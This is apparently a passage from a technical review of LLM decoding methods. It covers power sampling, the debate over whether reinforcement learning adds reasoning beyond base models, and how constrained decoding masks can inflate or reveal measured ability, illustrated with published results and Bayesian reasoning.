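*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) presents another version, based on the observation that a model is nearly certain of most tokens in a solution and uncertain only in a few clusters. The sampler skips blocks with no uncertain tokens, starts its rewrites just before the uncertain ones, and tries five rewrites at each step. With both methods running in the same software, it was up to 12.6 times as fast as the original. Its best scores with Qwen2.5-Math-7B were 75.8% on mathematics, 62.2% on code and 42.4% on science.

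No single setting gave both the largest speed-up and the best scores. The largest speed-up came on code, from a variant that rewrites only the current block. The best mathematics and science scores came from a variant that can also rewrite earlier blocks, which was 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast as the original sampler on those tests. Guo and colleagues reported results from the best of four uncertainty thresholds for each test. When they repeated the experiment with eight random seeds, the mathematics gain over the original sampler held up at the lower thresholds, but code and science showed no clear gain.

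### Whether the samplers reach their target

The samplers may work for a simpler reason than the theory suggests. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the samplers don't get close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Rewriting becomes a search that accepts almost any text more probable than the current one. In the estimate of ζ, one trial continuation usually outweighs all the others. A sequential Monte Carlo version started with 64 texts, but by the end they shared only six distinct beginnings.

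Talwar and colleagues then tried a cruder method, which writes 16 low-temperature texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for sequential Monte Carlo and 63.1% for low temperature alone. It reproduced the gains of sequential Monte Carlo only on mathematics, and did worse than low temperature alone on the science questions.

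Models can also be trained to match the power distribution itself. With this training, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, probably for the same reason that exact search gave empty translations. The instruction-trained version did better than with any sampler, scoring 78.4% on mathematics and 41.0% on science. So the samplers seem to work on the base model partly because they don't sample accurately from the power distribution.

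Training can succeed with a milder target. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a method that raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23.0 points with one output per question. This was 2.4 points above the published result for power sampling with 64 candidates. The trained models had an effective exponent of only 1.19 to 2.02, which may be why they avoided the collapse.

Power sampling also works badly with voting. Suppose three solutions with probability 0.2 each lead to the right answer and one with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong one. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 60% to 30%. Power sampling with α = 4 gives the right answer a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong answer 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested this on three newer models with four to nine billion parameters, weighting eight samples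 as the power distribution would. The weighted vote scored higher than a single sample in seven of nine settings, but lower than an equal vote over the same eight samples in seven of nine, by up to 18.5 points.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If sampling can recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning, the training may mostly make existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for this view using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability c, the chance of at least one success is

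pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly fail on one attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. This second figure is an oracle score because it counts a success if any attempt is correct, whereas power sampling returns a single output without checking it against the answer.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

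Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell steadily.

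On AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. It also gave the trained model's solutions high probabilities, although that check covered only two problems. The trained model's lower diversity explains part of the gap at large k, but raising its temperature didn't close the gap. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time used reasoning the base model already had, while distillation could add to it.

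### Right answers by luck

When k is large, a model can get a high pass@k score by guessing. On questions with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the chance that 16 guesses include the right answer is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 1,024 random guesses would still include the right one 64% of the time. A model that can rule out most of the numbers needs far fewer guesses to reach the same rate.

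*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. Softmax gives every token some probability, so without truncation that share would be 100% for every model. The paper proposes counting the problems that a model solves at or above a chosen rate instead. In the two-problem example, with the rate set at 50%, the count is one for the trained model and zero for the base model.

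Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from the image tests to limit lucky guesses, and the programming tests are hard to pass by guessing. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in school mathematics, and for five of six on AIME, leaving out an unclear case. Luck therefore can't explain the whole result, though the AIME sample is tiny.

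### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the base Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. It counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Another language model, with eight billion parameters, checked each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter count up to 1,024 attempts.

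The 2025 result is the more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. But the advantage was small on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva. The result also depends on the checker, which could be biased toward the trained model's writing style. Even if the checker was always right, a lead at 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that the base model could never produce the same reasoning.

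Other replies used longer or broader training. Wen and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' work on AceReason-Nemotron, which reported higher pass@k after reinforcement learning for k up to 1,024, and a lasting lead on recent programming problems that is harder to dismiss as luck. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond its limit, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher, as in distillation.

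The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning can make a rare solution common, which matters a great deal to someone who gets only one answer. The early training runs that Yue and colleagues studied did little more than this, but their results don't show that later methods can't do more. Mild sharpening can also make more problems solvable within a realistic number of attempts. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the power distribution, α = 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, while stronger sharpening lowered it.

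### Where latent ability has been found

The clearest evidence comes from models with about seven billion parameters, on problems with short, checkable answers. Sampling at temperature 1 understated the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics by more than 20 points, and recovering those points required no outside information. Ji and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-32B, whose mathematics score rose from 57.7% to 74.8% and whose code score rose from 39.2% to 79.3%.

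Power sampling helped much less when the model had already been trained with reinforcement learning. It raised DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's scores by only 1.0 point on mathematics, 2.5 on code and 3.1 on science. Current commercial models have all had extensive post-training, so they may behave more like this model than like the base models, but none of these experiments tested them.

Some of what better sampling recovers may not be reasoning. Wen and colleagues note that some of the older test problems may have been in Qwen2.5's training data, in which case a sampler that favours probable text could be retrieving memorised solutions. Results were less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests open-ended replies. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 8.59, but Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better with low temperature alone.

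## Whether decoding aids hide what a model cannot do

The decoding method can make a score understate a model's ability, as sampling at temperature 1 did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A decoding aid can also inflate the score by doing part of the task. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to measure.

A model's unaided ability is what it achieves with a stated, plain decoding method. Its latent ability is what better sampling alone can get from the same weights. System performance is what the model and its aids achieve together. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score at temperature 1 measured its unaided ability, and its higher score with power sampling came from latent ability. If a search program had put worked solutions in the prompt, the score might have come close to 100%, but it would have measured system performance and been weak evidence of the model's mathematical ability.

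### The argument

The case against taking aided scores at face value is short:

1. A claim about what a model can do is a claim about what its weights produce.
2. Some aids give every finished output a certain property, whichever model they run on.
3. A result that would occur with or without an ability is no evidence of that ability.
4. So when such an aid is on, outputs with the property are no evidence that the model could produce it unaided.

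Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNISTRUCT*, come close to stating this argument. They note that constrained decoding can guarantee a valid answer even if the model doesn't fully understand the format instruction, and they set out to test "the model's own capability" instead. They don't spell out the step about evidence, which is an ordinary rule of inference, so the full argument is a reconstruction.

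A decoding aid can hide a model's inability only in the property the aid guarantees. For example, a mask that forces the output to be valid JSON still leaves the model to fill in the city and the date, so a correct date is still evidence of the model's ability.

### What one pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a model either can or can't write valid JSON for some schema, and the two are equally likely before the test. An able model passes 95% of the time, and an unable one passes 10% of the time by luck. After one pass, the probability that the model is able is

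0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.905

The table compares this with a mask and with a partial aid, such as a helpful template. All the pass rates are invented.

| Decoding | Able model passes | Unable model passes | Probability of ability after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Partial aid | 98% | 60% | 62% |
| Mask | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. The ratio is 9.5 under plain decoding, so a second independent pass raises the probability to 99%. With the mask, the ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 50% no matter how many times the model passes.

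### Valid output from models of different sizes

A 2024 experiment by Koo and colleagues shows the same effect in real models. They gave Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B graduate-level science questions and asked for a JSON object with an answer and a step-by-step solution. Without a constraint on decoding, 9% of the smaller model's replies and 65% of the larger model's followed the format. With the constraint, all of them did. If a coin toss picked one of the two models and its reply was valid, the chance that the reply came from the larger model would be 88% without the constraint and 50% with it. Koo and colleagues checked only the format in this experiment, not whether the answers were right.

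*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, September 2026) scored format and content separately. It tested five small models with greedy decoding on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or writing function calls. The table gives the results as percentages, and XGrammar supplied the mask.

| Model | Valid, plain | Valid, masked | Content, plain | Content, masked |
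| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9 | 100 | 87.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.7 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9 | 100 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mask removed every format error, so the models no longer differed in validity. It also recovered much of the lost content score. Under plain decoding, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini had written the receipt's prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number, and the receipt had scored zero for content. With the mask forcing a number, the values were right, so the content score seems to have counted the format error a second time.

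Some content errors remained. One request needed two function calls, a web search and an email, but Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search with every decoder. The schema allowed a list with one call, so the output was valid. This task scored 0.2 out of 1, which accounts for all of the 5.7 points the model still lacked under the mask. Chavan concludes that the remaining gap depends on model size, but for this model the gap comes from a single task. A stricter schema could have forced a second call, but its author would then have been specifying how many calls the task needed.

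Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls with XGrammar and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The score depended only on whether each part of the call was present, much as coverage on CommonGen measures only whether the required words appear.

Two other studies from 2026 separate format from content in the same way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call the right function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* describes a system that designs electrical circuits with GPT-4o mini. Three circuits, or 2%, broke the schema. A mask can't catch a missing connection to ground, because that error is in how the parts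 connect. One of the three invalid circuits contained a relay, which the schema didn't allow. A mask would have forced another component in its place, giving a valid circuit that might not be what the user had asked for.

### Why OmniStruct leaves the mask off

Huang and colleagues' OmniStruct benchmark covers 15 datasets, with tasks such as finding names in text, filling in tables, calling functions and planning meetings. The prompt contains a JSON schema, but nothing forces the output to follow it. An answer that is invalid JSON or lacks a required field counts as wrong, whatever its content.

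This suits a study of the model's own capability and the second half of the paper, in which Huang and colleagues trained small models on examples written by GPT-4o. A mask during the test would have hidden any improvement in following schemas.

The disadvantage of testing without a mask is that one score mixes errors in the answer with errors in its format. Phi-4 scored 94.2% on school mathematics but 0.2% on meeting plans, where Qwen2.5-14B, a model of about the same size, scored 17.4%. Phi-4 may have planned badly, or it may have written good plans in invalid JSON. A second run with a mask would help show which happened.

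Huang and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-4o, using OpenAI's structured output service. Plain decoding scored higher on 10 of the 15 datasets and lower on five, and the scores never differed by more than 3.3 points. GPT-4o already follows schemas well, and the choice of method hardly affected its score.

### No decoder is neutral

One objection to the argument is that a model's weights produce only probabilities. Someone has to choose a decoding method before there is any text to score, so "what the weights produce" has no meaning without that choice.

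The choice of decoding method can greatly change a model's score. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with an output of all blanks and fills in several positions at each step, instead of writing from left to right. On one set of function calls in JSON, Dream-7B scored 63.9% with greedy decoding and 22.3% with sampling at temperature 1.

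Some published scores also depend partly on a decoding aid that readers may overlook. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) restricted models to a fixed set of labels by adding a large constant to the logits of every token that could lead to a valid label. Without this constraint, Llama 2 models scored lower, especially on datasets with many labels, although the general trends held.

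A claim about a model's unaided ability has to name the decoding method, but decoding methods are not all equivalent. Passing a JSON format test under greedy decoding or sampling is evidence of that ability, because neither method contains the rules of JSON and the model can fail. Passing under a mask that enforces those rules is not, because the model can't fail.

### Right content in the wrong format

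A stronger objection is that plain decoding can hide an ability too. If a model chooses the right function to call but misplaces a bracket, it gets no credit on a strict test. Fixing the bracket gives a more accurate measure of what the model can do.

Dang and Ermon's experiments support this for some tasks. They first had to adapt constrained decoding because a diffusion model fills several blanks at once. If "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, filling two blanks independently could produce "..", which is not a number. At each step, their method computes the probability of every valid combination for the blanks and draws from those combinations. The table shows results for Dream-7B with greedy decoding, in percent.

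| Task | Met the constraint unaided | Correct, plain | Correct, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls in JSON | 86.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Function calls in Python | 36.0 | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 38.0 | 36.4 | 92.4 |
| Countdown | 53.6 | 53.6 | 100 |
| SQL queries | 72.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 39.9 | 40.2 |

The Sudoku result is good evidence of hidden ability. The constraint enforced the grid's layout and kept the given digits, but it didn't enforce the row, column and box rules. A puzzle with four empty cells and one solution has 256 possible fillings, so luck can't explain the 92.4% success rate. Even without the constraint, about 96% of the grids with the right layout were correct, which already suggested this ability.

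Results for function calls are similar. Unaided, Dream-7B did far worse in Python than in JSON, but under the constraint it did almost as well in Python as in JSON. Dang and Ermon conclude that the models can work out what to call but struggle with how to write it. This conclusion needs some caution because the constraint also contains the names of the available functions, so if a request offers only one, the model no longer has to name it correctly on its own.

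In Countdown, the player must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on three given numbers. The study's constraint accepted only correct calculations that ended at the target, so the decoder enforced the success test itself. The study's two models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, both rose from about 54% to 100%, but any model would have reached 100% under this constraint, so the result is not evidence that either can do arithmetic.

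The decoding aid barely changed greedy accuracy on SQL and mathematics, although many of the unaided outputs had broken the constraint. Those outputs apparently had wrong content as well.

An aid can also turn wrong answers into right ones without revealing better judgement. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested small Qwen3 models on choosing one of ten tools for a request, or answering "None" if no tool fitted. The mask allowed only the ten names and "None". It turned 698 wrong answers into correct answers of "None", but in 545 of those cases the model had given no readable answer without the mask. In none of the cases had the model made the right decision and been marked wrong only because of the scoring rule on word order. Lee concludes that the mask restores readable output but not judgement.

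A model that always answered "None" would get every refusal right, so Lee paired each request that needed no tool with one that did. In English, adding the mask to one-line answers raised the smallest model's accuracy on requests that needed a tool from 16.5% to 43.0%, but lowered its share of correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. The first result alone is therefore not enough to show that the model became better at judging tools.

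The objection is therefore right about content but doesn't answer the argument about format. The 92.4% on Sudoku is evidence that Dream-7B can solve small puzzles, but not that it can lay out a grid, which it did only 38% of the time unaided.

### Users get the whole system

Someone who buys a calendar assistant wants the right meetings in the calendar and has no reason to care which part of the software closed the brackets in its output. Ray similarly treats test results as a property of the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and checking software together. In Ray's tests, SmolLM2's results differed even between two programs that enforced the same schema.

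System performance is the right measure for a decision about that product, but the score does not carry over to a setting without the aid. The model's unaided ability matters if it runs on a service that gives no access to token probabilities or has to write a format for which nobody has built a grammar. It also matters when a buyer compares two models by their rate of valid output, because a mask makes those rates equal.

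System scores can hide problems from users as well. In the main experiment, a mask made every output valid, but the answers got worse. Ray therefore recommends reporting four figures: how many outputs are valid, how many contain the right answer, how many a program can use successfully, and how many are valid but wrong.

### Field names that work as instructions

Form and content are harder to separate than the argument implies. When the decoder writes a field name in a JSON object, for example, that name becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next tokens.

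In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (April 2026) changed only the name of the field that held the reasoning. The name was either the neutral "steps" or a full instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning. Le also varied which name appeared in the schema shown in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, with masking and greedy decoding throughout.

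| Model | Neutral in both places | Instruction in the enforced name only | Instruction in the prompt only | Instruction in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

Changing the field name that the decoder enforced raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.8 points. It lowered Llama 3.2 3B's by 12, probably because the prompt still specified a field called "steps". When the prompt and the decoder used the same name, Llama gained 8 points. The pattern was stronger for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on harder mathematics, where accuracy fell from 41.8% to 24.0% with the mismatch and rose to 47.4% when the instruction appeared in both the prompt and the enforced name. Most of the other effects on that harder test were small or uncertain.

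Under a mask, either field name gives valid JSON every time, so validity is still not evidence about the model. But if accuracy rises when someone turns on a schema, the cause may be a helpful field name, which could have been included in the prompt instead. A fair comparison therefore uses the same wording with and without the mask. Le kept the fields, their order and the decoding software fixed for the same reason.

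### How much each aid adds from outside

Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of masking suggests a way to compare aids by how much information the constraint contains about the right answer. The more it contains, the larger the gain. Their extreme case is an "oracle constraint", which allows only correct answers reached by good reasoning, so every model would score 100%. A constraint that excluded every correct answer would be just as uninformative, because every model would score zero.

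The table extends their idea to the other decoding aids, ordered from the least outside information to the most. This order is a rough judgement, not a result from their paper.

| Aid | What it adds from outside the model |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature, truncation and power sampling | Nothing about the task |
| Majority voting, or MBR decoding with word overlap | A rule for when two outputs agree |
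| Format mask | The rules of the format, often already in the prompt |
| Lexical constraint or a guide trained to check for words | The required words, and pressure to use them |
| MBR decoding with a neural metric, or a guide built on a database | Learned knowledge of good translations or everyday facts |
| Validity constraint | Facts about the right answer, such as its length |
| Check that runs the program on the task's test case | Feedback on whether the answer works |
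| Retrieved text | Facts and wording, sometimes the whole answer |
| Oracle constraint | The answer |

An aid's name does not reliably indicate its place in the table. The Countdown constraint looks like a format mask but belongs in the last row. A lexical constraint belongs lower in the table if the required words come from the reference translation, and retrieval belongs higher if the passages are irrelevant. Power sampling, in the top row, adds no information, but it uses far more computation than a single draw, so it needs a different control.

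It also matters whether the model already had the information the aid supplies. For the AIME competition, Nguyen and colleagues limited answers to whole numbers from 0 to 999, a range their prompt had already stated. For the last-letter puzzle, the mask set the answer's length, which the model could otherwise have worked out by counting the names. An aid can also cause a failure. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports mathematics problems on which the constrained step failed to put the model's final answer in the answer field, so a failure with an aid doesn't prove inability either.

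### A test with four conditions

To separate the model's contribution from the aid's, a tester can run the same questions under four conditions:

1. Plain decoding, with the exact method and temperature stated.
2. The aid.
3. The aid on a much weaker model.
4. Plain decoding with as much computation as the aid uses.

The first condition measures unaided ability and the second measures the system. The third estimates how often a model without the ability would pass, which is the rate used in the Bayes calculation. If the weaker model does just as well with the aid, the aid probably accounts for the score, but if the weaker model does badly, the stronger model must be contributing something. For a mask, the weakest possible model is a program that picks valid tokens at random, which takes almost no compute.

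In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) ran the first three conditions on factual questions. They suspected that tests were marking right answers wrong because of their wording, such as "PSG" for the football club Paris Saint-Germain. Their decoder therefore let the model write only official names from a list. One version used a list of 3.6 million names, while the main version limited the list by question type, so a question about citizenship allowed only answers that the database gives for citizenship. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

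| Model | Plain | All 3.6 million names | Names of the right kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.5 | – | 2.5 |

The smallest model scored only 2.5 with the aid, less than the 5.1 that a program got by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. So the list didn't supply the answers, and the larger models' scores reflect knowledge in their weights. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from knowledge that plain decoding had hidden, because choosing from a short list is easier than producing a name without one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, requiring official names added 3.5 points and narrowing the list added another 10.2.

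Some answers changed in substance as well as wording. When asked for the language of an Indian television series, the model answered Punjabi under plain decoding but gave the correct answer, Hindi, under the constraint.

El Hamdani and colleagues also tried putting the list in the prompt, for questions where it was short enough to fit. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 20.8 to 32.5, almost the same as the 33.0 it reached with the mask. Most of the benefit for that model therefore came from having the candidates in the prompt rather than from being forced to use them. For SmolLM2 1.7B, the list in the prompt lowered the score from 8.0 with plain decoding to 4.3, while the mask raised it to 14.6.

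Comparisons between a model with the aid and a model without it are easy to misread. When both models had the aid, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 13 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model with the aid scored slightly higher than the larger model without it, and El Hamdani and colleagues describe the two models' knowledge as comparable.

Equal computation matters little when the aid is a simple mask, but a lot when it writes drafts or many samples. Reddy and colleagues, for example, got a gain from drafts with a small model, but most of it disappeared when both methods had the same number of tokens. If an aid uses ten samples, plain decoding should also get ten, and the answer should be chosen by majority vote or another rule that doesn't use the right answer. An oracle score, which takes the best of the ten, wouldn't be a fair comparison with an aid that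 returns one answer.

Even these four conditions can mislead if the aid changes several things at once. For example, a mask over tool names also stops the model from explaining itself, so Janghoon Lee added a run in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model, in Korean, the early stop lowered the share of correct refusals by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free writing with masked output would have shown a drop of half a point and suggested that the constraint had almost no effect.
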